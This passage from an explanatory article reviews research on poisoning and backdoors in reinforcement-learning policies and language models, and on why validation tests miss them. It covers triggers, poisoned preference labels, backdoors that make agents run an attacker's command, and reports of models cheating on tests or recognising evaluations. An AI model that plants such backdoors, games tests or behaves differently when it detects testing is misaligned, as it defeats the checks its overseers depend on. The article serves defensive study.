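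After such a deletion, the developer would need to validate the retrained policy again. An ordinary performance test would not be enough because it contains no trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest auditing responses to triggers immediately before and after each deletion, but did not develop or test this defence.

### When poison lowers ordinary performance

The value-gap bound assumes that the two policies behave identically without the trigger. Neural networks rarely satisfy this assumption, because the same weights determine behaviour with and without the trigger. Learning the harmful response can therefore damage ordinary behaviour, which validation can detect.

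In several experiments, poisoned policies performed worse even without the trigger. Under BAFFLE, a hopping policy trained with the BEAR algorithm lost about 35% of its return in normal conditions. Gong and colleagues suggest that BEAR's instability on this task may be the cause, since losses elsewhere were no more than about 6%. They also tried planting a backdoor through imitation learning, which reduced normal performance on the walking task by about 43%.

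When *CS-GBA* repeated the BAFFLE attack on a different hopping dataset, a CQL policy scored 951 without the trigger, while a clean one would score about 2,000. The paper's own attack kept that score at 1,941 when 5% of the records were altered, but the score fell to 937 when 10% were altered. On the walking task, the same increase lowered the score without the trigger from 3,430 to 2,382. An attacker who uses more poison to strengthen a backdoor may therefore make it easier to detect.

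The choice of trigger also affects the normal score. When *CS-GBA* used a trigger made of typical sensor values, the hopping policy's normal score fell to 978. The paper attributes this to the policy confusing ordinary states with triggered ones. In terms of the bound, p was no longer close to zero, so ordinary episodes included the harmful behaviour. The effect was much smaller on the other two robots, whose normal scores were 7% and less than 1% lower than with a rarer trigger.

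Attacks on online training show a similar range. In experiments on four Atari games, the attack by Cui and colleagues altered at most 0.003% of training steps, and the poisoned policies kept 94% to 100% of normal performance. Policies poisoned by an older attack kept only 78% on one game, and those poisoned by a variant of the new attack kept 79% and 83% on two games. Losses of around 20% would be easy to detect with a good clean reference.

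These failures are a reason to run ordinary performance tests even when backdoors are the main concern, but they do not show how often a real backdoor would fail in this way. An attacker can run the same tests before releasing the data and discard any version that produces a policy that performs badly, so the poison that reaches developers may be better hidden than the average attack in a research paper.

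### Getting a trigger through real sensors

In most simulated attacks, the researchers overwrite part of the policy's input. A real attacker has to get the sensors to record the trigger. BAFFLE's triggers for robots would require false velocity readings, which could mean tampering with the robot's hardware or software. Someone with that much access could probably disrupt a clean policy too. A backdoor would still give them more control, because small changes to the input that hardly affect a clean policy could cause a poisoned one to fail.

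A camera's input is easier to manipulate, since anyone can put an object in view. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested this with a small wheeled robot that navigated around obstacles using a camera and a laser range sensor. They placed printed patches on the floor, which changed the camera image but not the laser readings. The researchers trained the policies in a simulator and then tested them on the physical robot.

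| Policy | Reached the goal without the patch | Performed the attacker's action with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.1% | – |
| Three earlier attacks | 85.6–88.7% | 21.3–57.0% |
| New attack | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| New attack with three times as much poison | 81.6% | 89.4% |

The earlier attacks were much less reliable on the robot than their simulation results had suggested. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the sensors the attacker does not control. The same patch appears alongside different laser readings each time, so the policy's input never exactly matches the combination it learned in training. Random noise added in simulation is evidently a poor substitute for a real robot's changing viewpoint, lighting and surroundings. Adding such noise to BAFFLE's triggers reduced the average loss only from 31.0% to 30.4%, which had made the attack seem robust to variation.

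The new attack overcame much of this difficulty by training the policy on many versions of the patch. With one fixed pattern instead, the success rate fell from 83.5% to 43.4%. The training procedure also included extra updates that pushed the policy towards the attacker's chosen action, and someone who could only edit a dataset could not add these updates. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a physical trigger can work than that poisoned data alone would produce the backdoor.

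A developer would struggle to detect the new attack from ordinary runs. At the error rates used above, distinguishing its 89.1% success rate from the known clean rate of 91.1% takes about 1,900 runs on the physical robot. Detecting the more heavily poisoned policy would take only about 100. A single triggered collision would also look like an ordinary failure, because the clean robot failed to reach its goal in almost 9% of runs.

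Defences at the sensor can make the trigger harder to deliver, and Wang and colleagues list tamper-evident hardware, redundant sensors and detectors that reject physically inconsistent readings. Uploading poisoned data only plants the backdoor, so their attack still requires someone to present the trigger to the running policy, although they argue that uploading data is more practical for an attacker than interfering with a deployed system. Delivering the trigger is simpler when the policy takes text as input, as a language model does, because the attacker may only need to get a phrase into that input.

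Some triggers don't require false sensor readings. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defending policies while they are in use, distinguishes instant triggers, such as a patch in an image, from sequential ones, such as a series of actions over several steps. Gong and colleagues describe earlier research in which a malicious car activated a backdoor in a traffic-control policy by speeding up or slowing down. In another study, an opponent in a two-player game activated a backdoor with a series of legal moves. Redundant sensors would not help in these cases, because every reading is accurate.

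A medical trigger could work similarly. If a dosing policy reads hundreds of events from a patient's record, a rare but valid combination of entries could activate a backdoor without looking like a fault. Someone who could order tests or enter data might be able to produce that combination on purpose. The robot results do not show how reliably this would work. To test for such a backdoor, a developer would have to know which combination to try, or use a method that searches for triggers directly.

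## Damage that appears only when online learning begins

Some poison needs no trigger and takes effect when the agent starts to learn again. Validation with learning switched off tests a policy's actions, but not the critic that helped train it. Once online fine-tuning begins, the critic's estimates determine how the policy changes, so errors in those estimates can make the policy worse even if they had no effect while it was frozen.

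### A good policy with a faulty critic

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions with true values of 10 and 4. The log contains many examples of the first action and few of the second. A cautious offline algorithm such as CQL might estimate their values at 10 and 2, so the agent chooses the first. If poisoned data raised both estimates by 9, to 19 and 11, the agent would still choose the first action, and every test of the frozen policy would give the same result as it would without the poisoning.

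The trouble starts online, because the agent learns only about the actions it tries.

| Stage | Estimate for the first action (worth 10) | Estimate for the second action (worth 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean offline training | 10 | 2 | First |
| Poisoned offline training | 19 | 11 | First |
| After online experience of the first action | 10 | 11 | Second |
| After online experience of the second action | 10 | 4 | First |

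The agent switches to the worse action because the added error of 9 is larger than the gap of 8 between the clean estimates. If the poison had added only 7, the second estimate would have been 9 and the agent would have kept choosing the first action.

Policies that choose actions at random can have the same hidden fault. Many of them choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α controls how random the choice is. Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state multiplies every exp(Q/α) by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The number can even differ from one state to another, as Yu and Zhang (2023) point out in *Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*.

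The harm is temporary because an agent that overrates an action online will try it and observe the result. Levine and colleagues describe this as the natural correction that offline training lacks. With only two actions, the harm would also be small. If each try moved an estimate a tenth of the way to the true value, the agent would take the worse action twice and lose 12 in total.

Real tasks have many more states and actions to correct, and correction is slower because the critic computes its targets from its own Q-values. If every Q-value is 9 too high, the target r + γQ(s′, a′) is 9γ too high, so the updated values are still wrong. With γ at 0.99, it takes 219 complete rounds of updates to bring the error below 1.

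### An attack on the start of fine-tuning

Yu, Kang and Zhang's 2024 preprint, *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, describes an attack that aims to keep the frozen policy's performance normal and cause a large, long drop once online learning starts. They argue that earlier attacks on offline training lower performance during validation, so a developer can detect them and never begin fine-tuning. This is true if the developer has a trusted test and knows how well a clean policy should perform. Their attacker changes only rewards in the offline data, cannot see the developer's model and cannot interfere with online learning.

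Yu and colleagues measured offline performance by running the policy in the true environment without letting it learn. They acknowledge that neither the developer nor the attacker could do this in practice, and chose the measure because off-policy evaluation is highly variable. The poisoned policies therefore looked normal in a more reliable test than many developers can run.

They used four simulated tasks: the hopping, running and walking robots and Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal while avoiding holes. They trained policies offline with CQL and fine-tuned the robot policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), an online algorithm without CQL's conservatism. The attacker altered 2% of the transitions in the robot tasks and could alter any transition in Frozen Lake. The results are averages over five random seeds. The last column shows the results when the attacker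 simply added the same amount to each selected reward.

| Task | Return during fine-tuning | Drop | With equal additions to rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 0.65 to 0.3 | 54% | Stayed above 0.45 |
| Hopping robot | 3,000 to 2,600 | 13% | Hardly any drop |
| Walking robot | 3,800 to 2,500 | 34% | Varied between 3,200 and 4,000 |

The running robot's return also fell, but the preprint doesn't report by how much. In all four tasks, the poisoned policies performed about as well as clean ones while frozen. The abstract of the published paper by Yu and colleagues reports the same pattern without figures, so the figures here come from the preprint. The abstract also limits the claim to offline algorithms that regularise the critic, as CQL does.

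The walking result is the clearest of the three robot results. The clean walking policies' returns also varied during fine-tuning, between 3,200 and 4,000, but the poisoned policies' lowest return was about 700 below the bottom of that range. The hopping result is harder to interpret, because a 13% drop is modest and the preprint reports no spread between seeds. An attacker with full access to the developer's model lowered the hopping return further, to 2,000.

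The attacker cannot tamper with the online data, so Yu and colleagues expect the agent to recover eventually. An insulin controller with this fault would also recover, but only by giving patients bad doses and learning from the results.

### Clean agents get worse too

Performance often drops at the start of fine-tuning even when the data is clean, so a drop is weak evidence of poisoning. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) explains that the agent soon encounters states and actions that are missing from the log, where its Q-values can be very inaccurate. Updates based on those values can destroy a good policy. The risk is greater when the log is narrow, for example because a single policy produced it.

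Yu and Zhang showed that the critic alone can cause this damage. They trained a hopping policy offline, then used the fixed critic to update the policy on records from a robot acting at random. The policy's return fell even though the agent had collected no new data. The same happened with two other offline algorithms, including CQL.

Estimates that are too low can also mislead the agent. If the critic in the two-action example underestimated both clean values by 9, it would put the first action at 1. If the agent then tried the second action and raised its estimate above 1 before correcting the first, it would switch to the worse action. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found this problem in CQL. On a simulated pick-and-place task, CQL's performance fell when fine-tuning began and recovered as its Q-values rose to a realistic level.

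Some performance drops in policies trained on clean data are much worse than those in the poisoning experiments. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned policies for a simulated kitchen robot without keeping the offline data. Policies trained with CQL and IQL fell to a near-zero success rate and did not recover. Zhou and colleagues call a drop at the start of fine-tuning "unlearning", and use "forgetting" for damage that is nearly impossible to recover from.

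A larger log does not necessarily help. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) generated data with a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even when there was enough data to learn an optimal policy offline, fine-tuning quickly undid what the agent had learned. They suggest that a region of bad policies often separates the network weights of good offline policies from those of good online ones. To test this, they blended the weights from before and after fine-tuning in different proportions. In tasks where performance had dropped during fine-tuning, the blended policies performed worse than either original.

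An agent's performance while its policy is frozen can be a poor guide to how well it will learn online. Nakamoto and colleagues note that policies from more effective offline algorithms have often done worse in online fine-tuning, even on the same task. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a cautious policy did best when the online task matched the offline one, but a more optimistic policy did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed.

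The direction of the critic's error does not reliably separate poisoned agents from clean ones. The attack by Yu and colleagues makes estimates too high, but clean agents can also overestimate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Perspective of Q-value Estimation on Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that clean CQL policies usually overestimated the value of newly collected states and actions, compared with an online algorithm. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reports widespread positive errors in a clean SAC critic as the agent's performance deteriorated. Nakamoto and colleagues, by contrast, found clean estimates that were too low.

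Whether an agent recovers is not a much better clue to poisoning. Yu and colleagues expect poisoned agents to recover eventually. The clean CQL agent also recovered on the pick-and-place task, but the clean kitchen policies trained with CQL and IQL did not. A developer would need clean runs of the same algorithm on the same task to make a fair comparison.

### Comparing the critic's predictions with clean returns

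A developer can check the critic during ordinary validation by recording its estimate at the start of each episode and comparing it with the discounted return that follows. Zhang, Liu and colleagues express the error as a share of the true value:

(Q_estimated − Q_true) / Q_true

In the two-action example, the poisoned estimate of the first action's value is 19 and the true value is 10, so the error is 90%. The developer could discover this without trying the second action. Smaller errors take more episodes to detect, as do smaller drops in return.

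Zhang, Liu and colleagues also measured whether critics ranked states and actions in the right order, using a correlation called Kendall's τ. That measure would not detect the poison in the example, because adding 9 to both estimates leaves their order unchanged. The developer also has to check the size of the estimates.

The returns must come from a trusted environment, not from the log that trained the critic. They must also include the same terms as the critic's estimates. SAC's critic, for example, includes a bonus for random behaviour that is not part of the ordinary return.

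A wrong prediction does not prove that anyone poisoned the data, since critics trained on clean data can be badly wrong too. The test also covers only the actions that the frozen policy takes, so the critic may be unsound even if its predictions are accurate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues added noise to the policy's actions to cover more of them, which is easy in a simulator but could be dangerous with patients.

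They took their measurements to study why clean agents fine-tune badly, not to detect poison. Yu and colleagues left defences against their attack to future work, so it is unknown how well this comparison would detect it. The comparison should work best against a large error that affects both familiar and unfamiliar actions.

### Rehearsing online learning

A more direct test is to let the agent learn in a sandbox, a contained environment where its mistakes harm nobody. This tests the whole learning process, including the critic, the stored data and the algorithm's settings. Ordinary validation estimates J(π₀), the value of the frozen policy π₀, while a sandbox test also estimates J(πₜ), the value of the policy after t steps of online learning.

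*ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on stable fine-tuning, uses a measure that would suit a rehearsal:

largest drop = J(π₀) − lowest J(πₜ) in the first 100,000 steps

The paper applies this measure to success rates, but it works for any return. It does not capture how long a drop lasts, which matters because a small drop that lasts for weeks could harm more patients than a large one that lasts a day. To account for duration, de Lara and Shkurti add up the difference between the best possible value and J(πₜ) over all of fine-tuning.

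The largest drop is easy to overestimate because it depends on the lowest of many noisy measurements. Suppose a developer tests the agent 20 times during a rehearsal, with 10 episodes per test, and the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation of 600. Even if the policy never changes, the lowest of the 20 averages will typically be about 350 below the policy's true average return. Clean rehearsals measured the same way would show how large a drop to expect from chance and ordinary unlearning.

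If the largest drop had a standard deviation of 300 across runs, a developer would need about 10 rehearsals on the suspect data and 10 on clean data to detect an average increase of 400, assuming the same error rates as before. A developer without clean data can still set a maximum acceptable drop and reject any agent that exceeds it, whatever the cause.

The experiments by Yu and colleagues were in effect rehearsals with known poison. They suggest that a developer with clean runs for comparison could have noticed the damage in Frozen Lake and the walking task. However, the rehearsal would have to be long enough. The hopping policy's return was lowest after about 46,000 iterations, so stopping after 20,000 would have missed the worst of the damage.

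The rehearsal should also use the same stored data and settings as the real deployment. *ANCHOR* found that removing the offline data during fine-tuning can cause an early drop in performance, so a rehearsal that kept those data would be a poor guide to a deployment that discarded them. Differences between the sandbox and the real world can also affect learning. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* found that abrupt changes in dynamics can destabilise learning unless the agent updates its policy less often than its critic. An agent could therefore learn smoothly in simulation and still get worse on a physical robot.

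### Recalibrating the critic

Several methods reduce the drop in clean agents by correcting the critic, but they may not work when poison caused the critic's errors. Cal-QL guards against estimates that are too low by preventing CQL from pushing them below a reference value, usually calculated from the returns in the log. It would not lower the poisoned estimates of 19 and 11, and false rewards in the log could also make the reference value too high.

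Zhou and colleagues keep the policy frozen for the first 5,000 online steps, then train on the new data and discard the old log. They designed the initial phase to deal with clean estimates that are too low. Discarding the log would remove the false rewards, which stayed in the agent's stored data in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. However, the frozen policy mostly collects data about the actions it already prefers. In the two-action example, this would lower the first estimate to 10 and leave the second at 11, so the agent would switch. The method might still limit the damage, because it also uses ten critics and other safeguards against overestimation.

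Yu and Zhang go further by discarding the offline Q-values and rebuilding the critic from the policy:

Q(s, a) = log π₀(a|s) + Z(s)

The first term gives higher values to actions that the policy prefers, and Z(s) sets the overall level of the values in each state. If the policy chose the first action 95% of the time and trusted returns put that action's value at 10, the rebuilt estimates would be about 10 for the first action and 7.1 for the second. Correcting the first estimate would then not make the policy switch actions. But Yu and Zhang fit Z(s) to the offline data, so false rewards could raise both estimates again. The attack preprint came out after their method but tests only CQL followed by a standard online algorithm.

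*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant test of a remedy. Its method, RPEX, keeps the offline policy frozen and trains a new one alongside it. At each step, each policy outputs a candidate action, and the agent chooses between them using the critic's estimates, with a penalty for actions that are both improbable and low in value.

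In their main experiments, He and colleagues added random errors to 30% of the offline data and gave each online trajectory a 50% chance of corruption. They tested three robots with errors in the observations, actions, rewards or next states. The initial policies were trained with a version of IQL designed to resist corruption. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered their average score from 58.4 to 54.9, while RPEX raised it to 75.2. The difference was largest for the walking robot with corrupted actions, whose score fell from 85.9 to 48.8 with ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 118.9 with RPEX.

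These results show that RPEX can help when both the offline and online data are corrupt. Because both were corrupt, the results do not show how much of the harm came from the offline data. He and colleagues also tested deliberately chosen errors, but not the attack by Yu and colleagues. RPEX relies on the offline critic to choose between actions, so an attack on that critic could undermine RPEX.

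He and colleagues identify a second way frozen tests can miss damage. These tests often use the policy's most probable action at every step, while fine-tuning explores by sampling from all the actions. Corrupted data can give bad actions a small probability that the frozen test never reveals. If a policy had a 1% chance of taking a bad action at each step, 63% of 100-step episodes with sampling would contain at least one. A developer can check for this by running the frozen policy with sampling switched on.

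Remedies for performance drops with clean data can also conflict with protection against corrupted data. Zhou and colleagues make four updates for each online step to speed up learning. When the data were corrupted, however, He and colleagues found that frequent updates slightly reduced overall performance, although they helped when the corrupted entries were actions.

A developer can also keep the offline policy as a fallback, which would limit the harm from either kind of drop if the developer notices it quickly. Alternatively, the developer can freeze the validated policy while it collects new data, train a successor separately and validate it before release. The agent would adapt more slowly, but patients would never receive doses from an untested policy.

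## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is also a standard step in training language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Here too, developers test a frozen policy before releasing it, and an attacker may have altered its training data. Most of the language models in the experiments below are small by current standards. The data, rewards and tests all differ from those in the robot simulations, so these experiments are a separate kind of evidence.

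### How a language model acts as a policy

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. When developers train a chatbot from human preferences, they usually treat the whole response as one action, so the reward for a response is also its return. A model that works as an agent takes many actions in an episode. For example, it may run a command, read the result and choose the next command.

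Training has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good responses. Reinforcement learning then needs a reward, and no simple formula can score a piece of advice or an essay. Developers therefore ask people which of two responses they prefer, and train a reward model r to predict the choices. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, give the usual formula:

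P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If response A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The language model then learns to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. For tasks with a checkable answer, such as writing a command that produces a certain result, an automatic grader can supply the reward instead.

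An attacker can introduce poison at any of these stages by posting documents online that developers later collect for pretraining, contributing fine-tuning examples, labeling comparisons dishonestly, or publishing a compromised model for others to build on.

Language-model developers rarely use off-policy evaluation. They can run the frozen model on as many new prompts as they like and score its responses, so they don't need importance weights. They rely on benchmark scores, safety tests that try to provoke harmful responses, and held-out preference accuracy, which is the share of unseen comparisons where the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred.

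Benchmark scores can be hard to interpret even when no one has poisoned the model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the length of coding task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted rule-breaking attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

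### Reward models that pass on held-out comparisons

In two studies that poisoned preference data, held-out accuracy hardly changed. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest annotator who attaches a trigger word to some prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, added comparisons that favoured responses mentioning a particular company or group in a positive or negative light, without using a trigger.

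The last two columns of the table show tests for the planted behaviour. For Rando and Tramèr, they give accuracy when the trigger is present. For Baumgärtner and colleagues, they show how often the reward model scored a planted response above the one people had preferred.

| Reward model | Poisoned share | Held-out accuracy, clean | Held-out accuracy, poisoned | Targeted test, clean | Targeted test, poisoned |
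|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, 7 billion parameters | 0.5% | 73.1% | 74.5% | 73.3% | 42.5% |
| The same model | 10% | 73.1% | 74.1% | 73.3% | 27.2% |
| Rando and Tramèr, 13 billion parameters | 10% | 76.6% | 75.2% | 76.3% | 28.4% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, assistant dialogues | 4.6% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 22.2% | 87.8% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Reddit answers | 1% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 64.7% | 89.8% |

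Rando and Tramèr used about 2,200 test comparisons, so an accuracy near 73% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The small differences between their clean and poisoned models are therefore not evidence that poisoning changed accuracy. The targeted tests reveal the poison immediately, but a developer has to know what to look for. *GREAT* (2025) studies preference-data backdoors meant to respond to triggers absent from the training data, so even a developer who knows one trigger may need to try variations.

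In both studies the held-out comparisons were clean. A hold-out taken at random from the poisoned data would have misled developers. If 10% of its comparisons contained the trigger and a reversed label, the clean 7-billion-parameter model would agree with only 26.7% of the reversed labels and score 68.5% overall. The poisoned model would agree with 72.8% of them and score 74.0%, so a developer choosing between the two would pick the poisoned one.

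*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) gives upper limits on the return its methods lose when an attacker alters a fraction ε of the comparisons in a simplified class of problems. If the data cover every direction in the feature space well, the limit grows almost in proportion to ε. Under two weaker coverage conditions, it grows with the square root or the fourth root of ε. With 1% of comparisons altered, those factors are 0.1 and about 0.32, before multiplying by terms for the length of the episode and the number of features. These limits do not predict what would happen to a real language model. Like the robust estimators for logged data, the methods need ε as an input.

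### From the reward model to the policy

A poisoned reward model does not always produce a compromised policy. Rando and Tramèr found that 0.5% false comparisons were enough to mislead the reward model, but when they trained language models against their poisoned reward models, the backdoor reached the final policy only when about 5% of the comparisons were false. They suggest that small attacks are hard to carry through because the attacker does not directly control the responses during reinforcement learning. But 3% was enough when they trained for twice as long or restricted the poison to one harmful topic.

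When the attack worked, ordinary safety tests would have missed it. Rando and Tramèr scored responses with a reward model trained on clean data and found that, on prompts without the trigger, the poisoned policies' responses were about as harmless on average as those of clean policies.

Baumgärtner and colleagues show how reinforcement learning can amplify a behaviour that starts out rare. In their version, the language model generates 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the language model trains on the highest-scoring one. The attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model already produced the planted kind of response more than 5.3% of the time. At that rate, 32 independent responses have an 83% chance of including at least one of that kind. If the reward model always scored such responses highest, a single round of selection would raise their share of the training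 examples from 5% to 83%, or from 0.5% to 15%.

Over three rounds, the planted responses became steadily more common and reached at least 10% in 18 of 24 cases. In ten of the twelve cases with a positive message, the final model promoted the chosen company or group in at least 95% of its answers to test prompts. Anyone who read those answers would notice the promotion, but a developer who checked only the metrics might approve the model, since held-out accuracy was normal and the reward rose throughout training. Negative messages were harder to plant, and in five cases they appeared in 3% of answers or fewer.

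A clean reward model helped here too. Baumgärtner and colleagues used one to choose among the poisoned model's responses, and in the early rounds it picked few that contained the planted message. Once most of the responses contained the message, it picked those as well, because few others were available. The researchers recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data.

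### Backdoors planted before reinforcement learning

An attacker may poison a language model without tampering with its rewards. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models and found that the backdoors could survive later safety training. The experiment did not establish whether an outsider who can only add text to the pretraining data could create such a backdoor, or how much text that would take.

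Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, answered the second question for a simple backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Adding 250 poisoned documents installed the backdoor at every size, but adding 100 did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so quoting poison as a percentage would make the larger model look much safer than it was. Inspecting a random sample of the data would probably miss the poison, because a sample of 100 million tokens from the largest dataset would contain only about 0.1 poisoned documents on average.

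When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and it scored about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

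Some kinds of poison may need more than 250 examples. Rando and Tramèr concluded from their experiments that the poisoned share of the preference data mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts the model saw. Souly and colleagues also found that further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor, which switched the model's language. They did not test whether either backdoor would survive the later stages of training.

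In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using only clean data in every later stage. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker when it encountered the trigger.

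After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.0% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. This figure was 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning with automatic grading, so clean training removed practically none of the backdoor. The backdoor was stronger in larger models, with final figures of 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

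Neither benchmarks nor ordinary use would have raised suspicion. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. At the end of training, they chose the right command on a clean test 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean model. They never produced the attacker's command on that test, and on other prompts without the trigger they produced it in at most 0.06% of responses, or about one in 1,700. At that highest rate, a developer who recorded every command in 5,000 such responses would have a 95% chance of seeing the attacker's command at least once, so a large enough test that records commands might occasionally reveal the attack.

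Even tests that use the right trigger can give too low a rate. Immediately after pretraining, the backdoor rarely showed because the models had not yet learned the format of agent requests. It appeared after supervised fine-tuning, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have badly underestimated it. The measured rate also depends on the number of tries per prompt. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest finished model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of prompts. A test with one try per prompt would show a rate between about 0.35% and 10.5%, depending on how many of the 32 tries succeeded on those prompts.

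The earlier sample-size rule for triggers is harder to apply when the trigger is ordinary text. The text may be very rare in public benchmarks but appear every day at one targeted organisation, so a test on typical requests would reveal little about the risk to that organisation.

Reinforcement learning can make a compromised model look better. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning restored a coding agent's benchmark scores but did not remove its backdoor.

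### Safety tests with a confidence limit

Chittepu and colleagues adapted the Seldonian safety test to preference training. Their method uses human comparisons to train one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. A candidate policy passes only if the average cost of its responses to held-back prompts, plus a margin for error, is low enough.

In 30 trials with a small language model and a permitted failure rate δ of 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in 30 trials would happen only 4% of the time, so the result is consistent with the guarantee. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials did not show that the test can reject an unsafe model. In a single run at each of five limits, a standard method produced unsafe models at the two strictest limits, and the new method produced none.

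"Unsafe" in these results means a high average score from the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues also asked GPT-4, which had no part in the training, to compare how models trained with the two methods responded to 100 new prompts. It judged the new method's response less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, a smaller advantage than the cost model's scores showed.

The guarantee assumes that the held-back prompts are independent samples and that users will send the same mix of prompts after deployment. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may change, for example because people reword harmful requests to avoid detection. An attacker also deliberately changes the mix by supplying a trigger after deployment.

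The guarantee also measures harm by the cost model's scores. If an attacker has altered the comparisons used to train the cost model, the guarantee still limits those scores, but they no longer measure harm correctly. With 5% of comparisons poisoned, the smaller reward model in Rando and Tramèr's study scored the more harmful response higher in 72% of triggered cases. A cost model trained on such labels would probably give low scores to harmful responses under the trigger, so the candidate could pass even if the held-back prompts contained the trigger.

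### When a model recognises a test

Even without an attacker, test results can also mislead if the model recognises the test. A model that has learned a great deal about the world may notice that a scenario looks artificial and may then behave differently. In *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Nolan reported that Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested.

The problem has continued in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports on the capabilities and safety of its latest models. In the summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, but performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores are a bad sign if the tests are becoming more misleading.

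A simple calculation shows how recognition can distort a score. Let q be the share of tests that the model recognises, b_test its rate of misbehaviour in those, and b_real its rate when it takes the situation to be real. Then

measured rate = q·b_test + (1 − q)·b_real

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases and unrecognised tests, but in only 0.2% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 1.1%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.38%, and the successor looks almost three times as safe. A developer could correct the figure if they knew what share of tests the model recognises and how often it misbehaves in those tests, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

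Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they will be graded, which OpenAI calls metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI suggests that what a model believes the test is measuring may partly explain this. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so a test can be useful for comparing models even when its scores are wrong. This resembles the estimators that ranked robot policies correctly but misjudged their values.

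Test recognition resembles a backdoor because in both cases the model's behaviour depends on a cue that distinguishes testing from use. But a model can learn to recognise tests from ordinary training, so recognition is not evidence of poisoning, and its absence does not show that the training data were clean. Both test recognition and backdoors make good test results weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use. In a revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

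Developers can narrow the difference by making tests out of real use. In deployment simulation, which Transformer describes, they take conversations that users had with an earlier model and have the new model write the responses instead. OpenAI applied this to its own employees' coding tasks and found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 task in 400. Real conversations contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones, but they are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger unless someone was already using it when the conversations took place.

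## Checks that look beyond average return

A developer who suspects a backdoor can look for it directly instead of relying on performance tests, for example by searching for inputs that make the policy fail or by examining its network. Other checks filter the policy's observations or screen the data before training. Most of the evidence comes from simulated games in which the attacker controlled the whole training process, so it may not apply to backdoors planted only through a dataset.

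### Training an opponent to find the trigger

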